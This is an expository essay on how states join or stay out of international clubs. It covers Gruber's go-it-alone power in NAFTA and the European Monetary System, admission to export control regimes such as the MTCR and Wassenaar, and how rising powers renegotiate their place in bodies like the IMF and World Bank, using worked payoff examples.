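Founders have go-it-alone power when they would gain from a club even if nobody else joined. Once they form the club, other states can no longer choose a world without it. They can only join or stay out, and they join if staying out would be worse. Gruber (2001), in *Globalization and Political Conflict*, applies this argument to open markets. Some governments would like to go back to a time when every country restricted access to its market, but those that gain from open markets have removed that option.

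Suppose the founders and one outsider have these payoffs:

| | Founders | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Old situation, no club | 5 | 5 |
| Club without the outsider | 7 | 1 |
| Club with the outsider | 9 | 3 |

The founders go ahead because 7 is more than 5. The outsider then joins because 3 is more than 1, although it had 5 before. The club raises the combined payoff from 10 to 12, so the founders could give the outsider 2 to make up its loss and still have 7. But they don't need to, because the outsider will join for anything above 1.

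Suppose instead that the founders would get 4, not 7, from going ahead without the outsider. If the outsider refuses to join, they do better by giving up the club and going back to 5. The outsider's own payoffs haven't changed, but it can see that the founders would give up, so it compares joining, worth 3, with the old situation, worth 5, and refuses. The founders' threat to proceed without an outsider isn't credible if doing so would leave them worse off too, however much exclusion would hurt the outsider.

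If the founders' payoff from going alone were 4, they could still succeed by first binding themselves to continue regardless of what the outsider did. The outsider would then join, and the founders would get 9 instead of 4.

In practice, an outsider has to guess whether the founders would carry on without it. If it thinks the probability that they would is p, staying out gives it an average of 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p), or 5 − 4p. This is less than the 3 it would get from joining only if p is above one half, so an outsider that expects the founders to give up should stay out. Its payoff from staying out also rises if excluded states can build an alternative.

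### Voluntary joining, mutual gain and coercion

In a club of mutual gain, joining would give the outsider more than its original 5, say 6. This can be hard to distinguish from go-it-alone power, because in both cases the state signs freely, prefers membership to staying out and has no reason to leave while the founders remain committed. A signature is therefore evidence that a state prefers membership to exclusion, but not that it prefers membership to the situation before the club existed.

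Open coercion can also leave the outsider with payoffs of 5, 1 and 3, but the founders' motives differ. A state threatens a blockade to change another state's decision, and carrying out the threat usually hurts both. Founders with go-it-alone power would create the same club even if they knew the outsider would never join. Nordhaus's climate tariff falls between the two, because the club designs it to bring outsiders in, but a large importer such as the United States could profit from it even if they stayed out.

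The WTO's "single undertaking", which required states to accept nearly all of its agreements as one package, worked in a similar way. The United States and the European Community left the older trade treaty, so any state that refused the package would have lost the rights that treaty gave it in their markets.

### Mexico and Canada in NAFTA

The United States and Canada signed a free trade agreement in January 1988. Mexico, which depended heavily on the American market, now had to compete there with Canadian firms that would soon pay no tariffs. In 1990 President Carlos Salinas sought his own agreement with the United States. Canada joined the talks, and the three governments signed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1992. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber (1999) argues that nobody bullied the Mexican and Canadian governments into an arrangement they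 "genuinely, and intensely, disliked."

The main evidence that Mexico disliked the idea of a trade deal with the United States is how its leaders behaved before 1990. In 1987 the American senator Bill Bradley suggested a free trade agreement to Salinas, who was then planning minister, but nothing came of it. Shortly before he became president in December 1988, Salinas said the Mexican and American economies were too unequal for a common market. In early 1990 he looked first to Europe and Japan for investment, and turned to Washington when they offered little. Gruber argues that by then the trade deal between Canada and the United States had ended the situation Mexico preferred.

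Canada was a founder of the first agreement but joined NAFTA reluctantly. It already had free trade with the United States and traded little with Mexico, so NAFTA offered it few new benefits and ended its privileged position in the American market. But if the United States had signed a separate agreement with Mexico, only firms based in the United States would have had free access to all three markets. Canada could at least prevent that by joining the talks. A founder can thus lose from the enlargement of its own club if another founder can go ahead without it.

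### Italy and Britain in the European Monetary System

Gruber's other case is European monetary integration. In 1978 the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt promoted a European Monetary System, which began in March 1979. Its core was the exchange rate mechanism, under which most members kept their currencies within 2.25 per cent of agreed rates. This was harder for countries with high inflation, such as Italy and Britain, which might have to raise interest rates to defend their currencies.

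Gruber counts Italy and Britain among the losers, states that would have preferred no such system but found it harder to stay outside one that France and Germany would run without them. Both governments were reluctant. Italy did not commit itself at the December 1978 summit but agreed to join a week later, with a wider band of 6 per cent. Britain kept the pound out of the mechanism until October 1990, when it entered with the same wide band. The founders had by then run the mechanism without the pound for eleven years, which is good evidence that they did not need Britain.

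The different choices of Italy and Britain are harder to explain. Aspinwall (2000), in *Creating Stability*, concluded that neither economic circumstances nor interests explain why France and Italy joined the mechanism in 1979 and Britain did not. Many members of Britain's governing Labour Party feared that the mechanism would force the country into overly tight monetary policy. Gruber's theory can fit both decisions if Italy expected to lose more than Britain by staying out, but the founders' power does not explain why Italy would have expected this.

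Later events suggest the same. In September 1992 currency speculation forced Italy and Britain out of the mechanism. Italy returned in 1996 and later adopted the euro, but Britain never returned. For Italy, exclusion still seemed worse than membership. British governments found exclusion tolerable, even though ministers had judged in 1990 that the pound should enter.

### Why founders leave the rules loose

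In the payoff example, the founders need to offer the outsider only slightly more than 1, yet real founders often concede more. The European Monetary System, for example, allowed governments to change the agreed exchange rates. Gruber (2003), in *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations*, asks why powerful founders would accept such loose rules, which make it easier for reluctant members to escape their obligations. The usual answer is that negotiators cannot foresee everything an agreement should cover.

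Gruber suggests that founders may leave the rules loose on purpose because they worry about who will govern after them. A later government in a founding state may dislike the club, and if its support wavers, other reluctant members may get a chance to bring the club down. Loose rules let these opponents reduce their burden while staying in the club, so they have less reason to attack it.

Suppose strict rules give the founders 9 and the outsider 3, as before, but opponents who later came to power would end the club and return everyone to 5. Loose rules give the founders 8 and the outsider 4, and the same opponents would only soften them, leaving the founders with 7 and the outsider with 5. If q is the chance that opponents come to power, the founders can expect 9 − 4q from strict rules and 8 − q from loose ones, so loose rules are better for them if q is above one third.

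Giscard lost the presidency in 1981 to François Mitterrand, whose government considered leaving the exchange rate mechanism in March 1983. It stayed, after devaluing the franc against the German mark for the third time in less than two years. If the rules had been too rigid to allow this, France, one of the mechanism's two main founders, might have left.

But these rules also have a simpler explanation. Prices rose faster in France and Italy than in Germany, so fixed exchange rates would have made French and Italian exports steadily more expensive. Even founders who were certain to stay in power would have wanted some way to adjust the rates.

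In the published version of the chapter, Gruber (2004) argues that the states with the most influence over the rules are those that can remove the status quo or that dislike it least. This implies that founders should concede to reluctant members only what is needed to keep the club secure.

### Did the joiners really lose?

Balance-of-power theory predicts that weaker states will unite against a stronger one, which scholars call balancing. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance (2001) praised Gruber for new insights into why states join institutions even when this theory predicts they won't. But he disagreed with Gruber about why balancing has declined and why institutions have grown in number and strength.

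Go-it-alone power can explain why one outsider gives in, but not, by itself, why several outsiders don't join together. In the NAFTA talks, Canada and Mexico didn't do so partly because they wanted different things. Mexico's firmest demand was to protect its oil, and Canada's was to protect its cultural industries. Maxwell Cameron and Brian Tomlin found that such differences strengthened the American position, in a history of the talks reviewed by Fox (2004) in *The Politics of North American Economic Integration*.

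Mexico still won some of its demands. In another study Fox reviews, Sylvia Maxfield and Adam Shapiro concluded that the United States won on many issues of legal principle, while Mexico won on agriculture and energy. Fox doubts that Mexico won on agriculture, because it gave up protection for corn, its most important crop, in return for gains in orange juice.

A more serious objection to Gruber's Mexican case is that Salinas may have wanted NAFTA. Frederick Mayer, whose book Fox also reviews, argues that Mexico pursued it partly to overcome domestic opposition to economic reform. Cameron and Tomlin likewise argue that leaders of weaker states can use foreign pressure to push through painful changes, tacitly allying with the stronger state against their own constituents. If so, Salinas gained from NAFTA at the expense of his opponents at home.

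Italy's leaders may have had a similar motive. According to *Two Decades of Italian Euro-Membership*, Italian elites increasingly saw their country as ungovernable and supported European integration as a *vincolo esterno*, an external constraint that would make reform possible. If so, part of the appeal of membership was the discipline that Gruber counts as a drawback.

The answer therefore depends on whose losses count. Gruber looks mainly at governing politicians, who care most about the short run. A country's economy may gain from membership while its government loses, or the other way round, so evidence about NAFTA's effects on jobs or income cannot settle whether Salinas joined at a loss. Those effects are also hard to separate from the effects of the 1994 peso crisis and the rise of Chinese exports.

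### Changes of government

States may also join because a new government has different goals from the last one. *Mexican Trade Liberalization and NAFTA* traces Mexico's turn towards free markets to President Miguel de la Madrid, who governed from 1982 to 1988, before Canada's trade agreement with the United States took effect. Salinas then sped up the reforms. *Reform from Without versus Reform from Within* describes pressure to reduce the state's role in the economy, both from Mexico's ruling party and from NAFTA and the WTO. Such a party could have sought free trade even if Canada had never signed its agreement.

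Salinas had been in office for more than a year when he changed course, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But the timing does not prove Gruber right either, because by early 1990 the collapse of communism had drawn European attention and investment towards eastern Europe. That worsened Mexico's alternatives independently of the Canadian deal.

Canada offers a clearer test. Jean Chrétien's Liberals won the 1993 election after promising to renegotiate NAFTA, but their government brought the agreement into force on schedule in January 1994 with its main text unchanged. A change of government cannot easily explain why a party that had criticized the agreement went ahead with it. Gruber's theory can explain it if the Liberals disliked NAFTA but thought staying out would be worse.

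### Checking preferences that nobody can observe

Nobody can observe what Salinas would have chosen if Canada and the United States had never signed their agreement. Governments' statements during negotiations are poor evidence of what they want, because seeming reluctant can win concessions and seeming enthusiastic can win support at home. Later regret does not help much either. In November 2018, 43 per cent of Italians thought their country would be better off outside the EU, but that is little evidence of what Italian leaders wanted forty years earlier.

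Statements and decisions from before the founders acted are more useful, because leaders then had less reason to bargain over terms that did not yet exist. Another useful check is whether the founders went ahead when a state refused, as they did when Britain kept the pound out in 1979. Mexico's early reluctance and later application fit Gruber's theory, but its leader could also have changed his mind about the benefits of free trade. Private records comparing the agreement both with the world before 1988 and with being left out of it would be stronger evidence.

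Another check is how other members react when a founder loses interest. Gruber noted in 2001 that the United States could halt the movement towards open markets if it changed its mind. *North American free trade is gone, dead and buried* (Herman 2026) reported that Donald Trump said in June 2026 that he was "not looking to renew" the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020. When Trump threatened to leave NAFTA in 2017, Canada and Mexico both worked to keep it, although they should have welcomed its end if they still preferred the world before NAFTA.

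This does not show that they gained by joining. By 2017 firms had spent more than twenty years building factories and supply chains around free trade in North America, and ending the agreement would not have restored the economy of 1988. A state that joined a club at a loss may later defend it because leaving would now make the state even worse off.

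## Why supplier groups are pressed to admit every capable supplier

In a supplier group, states that can export a sensitive good, such as missile parts, agree not to sell it to buyers they consider dangerous. Members have reason to want every capable supplier inside, even a small or unfriendly one, because a state outside the group may make the same good and be willing to sell it to those buyers. The founders of a trade agreement, by contrast, can often go ahead without a reluctant state.

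A supplier group resembles a cartel. Its members agree to withhold goods, each could profit by breaking the agreement, and outsiders can sell to the customers they turn away. Critics have long attacked the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), one of the main supplier groups, as an "exclusive cartel" that holds back emerging economies (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022, *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*).

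Members of a supplier group give up sales for the sake of security, and they fail if the buyer gets what it needs from anyone else. Denial is therefore close to a weakest-link good, and the group has to worry even about a small country with one good factory. A cartel, which withholds goods to raise their price, mainly needs the large producers because it can still make money if a small one outside undercuts it.

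### How outside sellers undo a refusal

Suppose all the members refuse to sell to a buyer, and each capable supplier outside the group independently sells to it with probability 0.2. With one outside supplier, the probability that the buyer finds no seller is 0.8. With five, it falls to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, because all five must refuse. With ten, it is about 0.11.

| Suppliers outside | Chance that denial holds | Chance after one of them joins |
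|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Each supplier that a supplier group admits is worth more to it than the last, so the pressure to admit suppliers grows as fewer remain outside. In Buchanan's example of a shared swimming pool, by contrast, each new member saves the others less money than the one before.

The calculation assumes that suppliers decide independently. If all five would sell in exactly the same circumstances, denial holds with probability 0.8 however many suppliers there are, and admitting four of them achieves nothing. The chance that denial holds can also be lower than the table shows, because a buyer that several suppliers have turned down may offer the next one more money.

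Suppliers also differ in how willing they are to sell. Suppose one of the five sells with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.1 each. The chance that none of them sells, so that denial holds, is 0.26. Admitting the eager seller raises this to 0.66, while admitting one of the others raises it only to 0.29. So the most valuable recruit may be the state whose promises the members trust least.

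### The cost of another veto

The main supplier groups decide by consensus, so every new member can block a decision. If each of 42 members independently accepts a proposed control with probability 0.98, all of them accept it with probability 0.98⁴², or about 0.43. For a group of seven, the probability is about 0.87.

This too assumes that members decide independently, whereas real governments can redraft a proposal until the objectors agree. One hostile member can affect the chance of agreement more than many friendly ones. If one of the 42 members accepts proposals with probability 0.3 and each of the others still accepts with probability 0.98, the chance of agreement falls from 0.43 to 0.13.

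Combining the two calculations shows when to admit a supplier. Suppose a new control works only if every member accepts it and no outsider sells. Admitting a supplier removes the 20 per cent chance that it will sell but adds the chance that it will block the control, so admission helps if the supplier would accept more than 80 per cent of proposals. A state that would accept 98 per cent is well worth admitting, but not one that would block every third proposal.

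This result could change if the newcomer kept selling after it joined, because the group would then gain nothing and have one more member with a veto. It could also change if the other members adopted a control on their own after it was vetoed, because the veto would then do less harm.

### Three export control regimes

The MTCR, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group each keep a common list of goods that members agree to control. Each government still decides for itself whether to grant an export licence. Many of the listed goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

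| | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Missiles, drones and related technology | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Chemical and biological materials and equipment |
| First year | 1987 | 1996 | 1985 |
| Founding members | 7 | 33 | 15 and the European Commission |
| Members in the latest counts | 35 | 42 | 42 and the EU |
| Newest member | India, 2016 | India, 2017 | India, 2018 |

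The G7 states created the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) after negotiating in secret from 1983. According to Brockmann and colleagues, it expanded in the early 1990s partly because Argentina's Condor II missile programme had obtained technology from several Western states. Most of the first new members were Western, but Russia and South Africa joined in 1995. Since 2004 the members have admitted only India.

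Of the 13 states that exported newly produced missiles with a range above 280 kilometres between 1987 and 2021, eight are MTCR members. If each of the other five had a 0.2 probability of selling, a buyer refused by the members would still find a seller about two-thirds of the time. Past and current suppliers outside the MTCR include China, Iran, Israel, Libya and North Korea. Iran and North Korea have no interest in joining, so a more open admission policy would not bring them in.

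The groups' entry criteria partly reflect the need to include every capable supplier. MTCR's *Membership* says that members tend to consider whether an applicant would strengthen efforts against the spread of missiles, is committed to those efforts for the long term, and enforces effective export controls. Wassenaar's members ask, among other things, whether an applicant produces or exports arms or industrial equipment, and whether it follows the other regimes' lists. The Australia Group looks for states that make, export or trans-ship the goods it controls. Trans-shipment matters because a country that makes none of these goods can still pass them on to a forbidden buyer.

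Because the MTCR admits members by consensus, existing members can apply different criteria in practice. By 2022, Türkiye had blocked Cyprus's application for many years. Russia had refused every applicant from the EU or NATO since Bulgaria's admission in 2004, although at least nine more EU members had applied. Brockmann and colleagues found that disputes unrelated to missiles had influenced admission decisions. When the MTCR admitted Russia, it gained a supplier but also a member that could block later enlargement.

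India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) after years of preparation and with American support. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* records that India committed itself to the MTCR's guidelines in 2008 and applied for membership in June 2015. Italy blocked the application that October, but the members admitted India in June 2016. India did not have to give up its own missiles, because the MTCR restricts members' exports, not the missiles they build for themselves. Nine other countries had applied in 2015, and none got in. India then joined Wassenaar in December 2017, according to the encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and the Australia Group in January 2018.

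China has been less successful. It applied to the MTCR in 2004, but several members opposed its admission. The United States cited weaknesses in China's controls on missile-related exports. Russia supported China's membership and said in 2008 that the MTCR should open up to states with significant missile technology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, last updated in 2026, still lists the application as under review.

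Admitting China would reduce leakage only if membership led China to sell less, which the American objection puts in doubt. Admission would give China a veto and access to the intelligence members share about missile programmes. It might also make it easier for China to buy members' technology, because governments consider a buyer's membership when they license exports.

### Controls adopted without Russia's consent

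Wassenaar has grown much less than the MTCR in proportion to its original size. It began with 33 members, according to the WTO, and now has 42, including Russia and Ukraine. Agreement on new controls became harder after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), a law firm's commentary, says Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the list since then.

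Russia's veto seems to have stopped contested additions, but the arrangement continued to make routine revisions in 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated control-list entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, removed certain temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, and reviewed pending membership applications. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, likewise describes small updates across the regimes that year.

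Other members responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed a way for the EU to do this, as National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains. EU law allows the Commission to add items to the EU control list that reflect international commitments by the member states, so the member states could commit themselves to a control that Wassenaar had failed to adopt, and the Commission could then list it.

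They first did so in May 2025. In September the Commission added quantum technology, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to its list. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) described this as a way around the Russian veto. The EU published a second set of such controls in November 2026. Norway, which is outside the EU, copies the EU list into its own regulations, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

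Controls of this kind leave Russia, and any other state that does not adopt them, free to sell. That matters a great deal when several makers outside the adopting states can supply the goods, and little when none can. Separate national lists can also diverge, and a company may then need a licence in one country to export something that its competitor in another can export freely.

Changing the voting rules would address the problem more directly. Brockmann and colleagues suggest that the MTCR consider qualified majority voting for some non-binding decisions. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* suggests a majority or two-thirds vote in certain areas. But the MTCR makes every decision by consensus, so any member that benefits from its veto could block the change.

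### When a state costs too much to include

Members of a supplier group have a reason to recruit every capable seller, but some states may demand more than their cooperation is worth. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) developed a theory of which states to leave out. The theory is about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) rather than a supplier group. All but five of the treaty's members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

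In Verdier's model, the nuclear powers act together to get other states to promise to give up nuclear weapons. They can reward a state for joining, punish it for staying out, and punish it for cheating after it has joined. A state with a dangerous neighbour has more to lose by giving up nuclear weapons, so getting its promise takes larger rewards or punishments.

The nuclear powers can offer every state the same treaty, which takes only one negotiation but gives some states more than they needed to sign. Or they can negotiate with each state separately and give it only what it needs, but then they have to negotiate many times.

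In a simplified example without the punishments, ten states want payments of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each negotiation costs 2.5, and the nuclear powers value each state's promise at 10. One treaty that pays 3 to each of the three cheapest states costs 11.5, including the negotiation, while three separate deals would cost 13.5. Extending the treaty to the fourth state would mean paying 4 to all four, which would add 7 to the cost, while a separate deal with that state would add only 6.5.

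| Payment a state wants | Cheapest approach | Verdier's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The treaty alone | Mexico, Morocco, Sweden |
| 4 to 7 | The treaty plus a separate deal | Norway, South Korea, Taiwan |
| 8 to 10 | Leave the state out | India, Israel, Pakistan |

The eighth state's promise would cost 10.5, more than it is worth to the nuclear powers. South Korea belongs in the middle group because it needed both threats and promises. When it planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction there, but also promised to keep its military presence in the country.

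Verdier tested the theory using the dates on which states ratified the NPT. In one version of the analysis, covering 157 countries, states in a lasting rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41 per cent lower than similar states without one. A security guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union raised the rate by 71 per cent. The exception was the Rio Pact, an alliance between the United States and Latin American states, whose members were slower to ratify. Verdier had no ready explanation for this.

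These results conflict with Koremenos and colleagues' conjecture that sharper disputes over gains lead to wider membership. In the case Verdier studied, such disputes made cooperation harder to secure and kept some states out.

The NPT can survive the absence of a few buyers, but only if the suppliers stay united. India's nuclear test in 1974 led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for exports of nuclear fuel and equipment. But the suppliers soon split. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium supply, while France, Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build fuel plants for customers. States outside the NPT then had less to fear from staying out.

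Verdier found that states ratified the treaty at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, when the suppliers were divided. The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot separate the effect of the suppliers' return to cooperation from that of the Cold War's end, because the two happened at the same time. Verdier removed his variable for the post-Cold War years from this test because of that overlap.

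### Following the lists without joining

Unilateral adherence, in which an outside state promises to apply a group's rules without becoming a member, is a common compromise. If an outside supplier keeps that promise, the buyers that members refuse can no longer buy from it, and it gains no veto. In the earlier example with one outside supplier, denial would be certain to hold, as it would if that supplier had joined, and the chance of agreement among the members would stay the same.

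Adherence suits the MTCR particularly well because its members' own commitments are political rather than legally binding, so an adherent can make much the same promise as a member. Since 2014 a state has been able to become a formal adherent by notifying the French foreign ministry, which handles the MTCR's communications, that it will control everything on the list and accept later changes. No member has to approve. Cyprus, whose membership application Türkiye had blocked, has since become an adherent, as have Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia.

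Outsiders also have their own reasons to follow the lists. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires all states to have effective export controls, and they can use the published lists instead of drawing up their own. MTCR adherents receive briefings on changes to the list and can propose changes.

Even so, only four states have become formal MTCR adherents in twelve years. Brockmann and colleagues suggest that some governments see adherence as "second class membership" and fear that it may never lead to full admission. The benefits of adherence have depended on the enthusiasm of each year's chair, and officials in many countries do not know about them. The Australia Group has also gained adherents slowly. Albania and Montenegro became adherents in 2025, the first since Kazakhstan in 2015 (Australia Group, 2026).

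Some states follow a supplier group's rules without being formal adherents. Many countries outside the Australia Group use its lists in their own laws. Israel adheres to the MTCR's guidelines less formally, and China has agreed to apply them. But such promises may be weaker than they look, because each government interprets the rules for itself. MTCR members also tell one another which export licences they have refused. An outsider that doesn't know about these refusals may apply the same list in good faith and still sell to a buyer that members have turned away.

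## Shifts in relative power and the founders' wish to lock in rules

A state that a club's founders could safely leave out may be one of the world's largest economies thirty years later. Its growth changes the terms on which it would join and gives the founders, who can see their lead shrinking, a reason to settle the rules before that state joins.

### How a rising outsider gets better terms

A state's outside option is the best result it can get without the club or the deal on offer. In the payoff example used for Gruber's theory, the outsider's entry raised the two sides' total from 8 to 12, and they split the extra 4 equally.

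If the outsider grows, it has a bigger market and more partners to choose from, so staying out gives it 4 instead of 1. The founders can achieve less without it, so going alone gives them 5 instead of 7.

| | Before the outsider grows | After |
|---|---|---|
| Founders without the outsider | 7 | 5 |
| Outsider without the club | 1 | 4 |
| Total if it joins | 12 | 12 |
| Founders' share, splitting the gain equally | 9 | 6.5 |
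| Outsider's share, splitting the gain equally | 3 | 5.5 |

The outsider's share nearly doubles, although the club produces no more than before. Either change alone would have raised the share, to 4.5 if only the outsider's alternative to joining had improved and to 4 if only the founders' need had grown. If the outsider could get more than 7 on its own, no deal would make both sides better off.

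Founders who wait therefore have to give the outsider a larger share. They could instead admit it while it is weak and fix its share at 3, but this works only as long as it can get less than 3 elsewhere. Once it can get 4, the founders would have to offer more or lose it.

### Enlargement during the financial crisis

From the mid-1970s, the leaders of the G7 discussed the world economy at yearly summits. The group became the G8 when Russia joined. In November 2008, with banks failing in the United States and Europe, President George W. Bush invited the leaders of the G20 to Washington instead of convening the G8. Until then, the G20 had been a forum for finance ministers and central bank governors. Its members included China, India, Brazil and other large developing economies. In September 2009, its leaders declared it their main forum for economic cooperation.

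Economic weight had shifted well before this. Wade, in *Emerging World Order?*, notes that China and several other developing economies had come to match or overtake the middle-ranking members of the G7. An article translated by JIIA, a foreign-policy institute in Japan, a G8 member, describes the result as the G8 summits losing control of world economic governance to the G20.

Bodies that write financial rules soon followed. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much of their own money, called capital, banks must hold against losses. In early 2009 its 13 members were Japan, the United States, Canada and ten countries in western Europe. In March, the Basel Committee (2009) invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia and South Korea. In June, the Basel Committee (2009) invited the remaining G20 countries (Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa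 and Turkey), as well as Hong Kong and Singapore.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' summits on the world economy | 8 countries and the EU | 19 countries and the EU |
| Basel Committee | 13 members | 27 members |
| Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems | 14 members | 23 members |

The Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems (2009), a group of central banks, reported its enlargement in July. The Financial Stability Forum (2009), a group of financial officials and regulators, had already invited the eleven G20 countries that were not members, along with Spain and the European Commission.

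The biggest change before these invitations was that the founders could achieve less alone, which the example represents as the fall from 7 to 5. They wanted other large economies to spend more and to apply stricter banking rules. Days before the Washington summit, China announced a spending programme worth about $586 billion. Spillovers from outsiders do not explain the invitations well, because the crisis began in the members' own banks. Neither does competition from a rival club, because the newcomers had not built their own committee of bank regulators.

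The timing suggests that economic growth alone was not enough to get a country into these clubs. China's economy had been growing quickly for three decades, yet the Basel Committee did not admit it until the financial crisis, and then doubled its membership within three months. The G20 also largely determined who joined. The committee's chairman, Nout Wellink, said the March enlargement responded to a call from G20 leaders for the main standard-setting bodies to review their membership.

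The G7 did not admit China, India or Brazil. Its members kept it small and moved much of its economic work to a wider group. A club can therefore lose importance to a larger forum while its own membership barely changes.

### Why Japan rose faster in the World Bank than in the IMF

Members whose power is growing can make the same kind of bargain, because a member with a good outside option can threaten to leave or withhold money. Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* that the strength of this threat depends on the policy area.

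Large and small donors, public or private, can all provide development aid, so a member that is unhappy with one development bank can spend its money elsewhere. Lending in a financial crisis is harder to duplicate, because the lender needs large sums at short notice, access to sensitive information about many countries, and enough members to give it political cover when it imposes unpopular conditions. Lipscy concludes that organizations facing competition must adjust to changes in power or lose members, while those without competitors can resist change for decades and remain important.

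Lipscy tests this on the World Bank, which lends for development, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial crises. He writes in *Explaining Institutional Change* that the two have identical membership and internal rules, so neither membership nor rules can explain why one adjusts faster than the other.

Japan had the world's second-largest economy in 1980 but ranked fifth in IMF votes, according to Lipscy, interviewed in Stanford News Service's *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*. Japanese officials pressed for more votes in the IMF and the World Bank and threatened to withhold contributions. *Japan's Multilateral Assistance Leadership* (2016) describes how Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in the 1980s through capital subscriptions, payments for cheap loans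 to poor countries and special funds. IMF members did not agree to raise Japan's representation until the early 1990s, according to ECIPE's *The Tragedy of International Organizations in a World Order in Turmoil*.

Even at the World Bank, Japan's reward for its contributions was modest. *Global Cheapskates*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported in the mid-1980s that Japan paid for almost 19 per cent of the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. But Japan's share of the Bank's own capital, which determines votes, was only a fraction of a percentage point larger than West Germany's.

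The threat to leave also fails sometimes. The United States threatened to withdraw funding from the International Fund for Agricultural Development and obtained voting rules it preferred. When it made a similar demand at UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organization, where each state has one vote, the other members refused and the United States left. By Lipscy's account, serious reform did not begin until 1999.

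Making room for one rising state can also anger others. In 1926 the League of Nations planned to give Germany a permanent seat on its Council but refused to give one to Brazil or Spain. Both announced that they would leave. Spain changed its mind, but Brazil left and never returned.

China's experience at the World Bank fits Lipscy's theory less well. Vestergaard and Wade (2025), in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*, found that reforms between 2008 and 2010 moved about 4.6 percentage points of the votes to developing and transition countries. They consider the change modest compared with the shift in the world economy, and China, India and Indonesia badly underrepresented. Argentina holds more shares than Indonesia, although its economy is little more than a third as large.

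One reason is that every member has a "pre-emptive right" to buy enough of any newly issued shares to keep its percentage, so any member can block the dilution of its vote. Another reason is political. Vestergaard and Wade report that the United States resists a large increase in China's votes, that European governments do not want to give up seats, and that Japan is determined not to fall behind China. Japan won its rank in the 1980s by demanding that votes follow economic weight, and it now defends that rank.

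The IMF has also been slow to change its vote shares. A major change needs 85 per cent of all votes, and the United States holds a little over 16 per cent, enough to block it alone. Members agreed to such a change in 2010, but it took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect the next opportunity in 2028.

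Lipscy's comparison is good evidence that competition helped Japan, because the two organizations were alike in so many other ways. It is weaker evidence of how much an organization will concede to a state that its leading members fear, because Japan was an American ally in the 1980s, while China is a rival. China also had an alternative that should have strengthened its bargaining position, since it could found its own development banks and helped to do so.

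### Why leading states accept limits on themselves

Founders who expect to decline may try to lock in their rules by offering other states generous terms early. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry studied the settlements that leading states made after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. He argued that a state that has just become the most powerful can dominate the others, withdraw from their affairs, or give up some freedom of action in return for an order that they will accept and keep.

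The payoff example shows why this last choice can be worthwhile. Suppose the outsider grows halfway through the club's life, and the quarrel over new terms then lowers each side's payoff by 1.

| | Founders now | Founders later | Founders' total | Outsider's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most now, renegotiate later | 9 | 5.5 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| Agree on lasting terms at the start | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 9 |

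The lasting terms give the founders 1.5 less now but 2 more later. The outsider gets 4.5 in each period and stays after it has grown, because it could get only 4 elsewhere. But if it could get 5 elsewhere, it could credibly threaten to leave, and the founders would have to reopen the terms.

Weaker states have to believe that the leading state will keep its promise. According to Ikenberry, institutions help because they commit the leading state to procedures and give others a say. He thinks democracies can make such promises more credibly because outsiders can watch their decisions and lobby them. In his account, the United States went furthest with this approach after 1945, when it helped found NATO, the IMF and the World Bank. President Woodrow Wilson had sought a similar bargain through the League of Nations after 1918, but the US Senate rejected membership.

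Later arrivals may accept rules they did not write if those rules protect them from pressure and open markets to them. Building a replacement institution is also difficult, especially if most of their partners already use the existing one. Lipscy says the United States and organizations such as the IMF promoted openness that helped China grow, which gave it a larger stake in the existing order than earlier rising powers had.

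But a state that benefits from the rules grows stronger, and may then want to change them. Boston University's *Book Launch* describes this pattern in Gregory Chin and Kevin Gallagher's history of China's dealings with the IMF and the World Bank since 1980. For its first two decades as a member, China largely adopted their standards and took their loans and advice. It later pressed for changes from inside the two institutions, and eventually made rules outside them.

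The leading state may also no longer want to be bound by the rules. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that nationalist leaders in the United States, China and Russia have distanced their countries from multilateral institutions because they see these institutions as constraints on national power. This is a problem for Ikenberry's bargain, in which weaker states accept the rules partly because the strongest state accepts them too.

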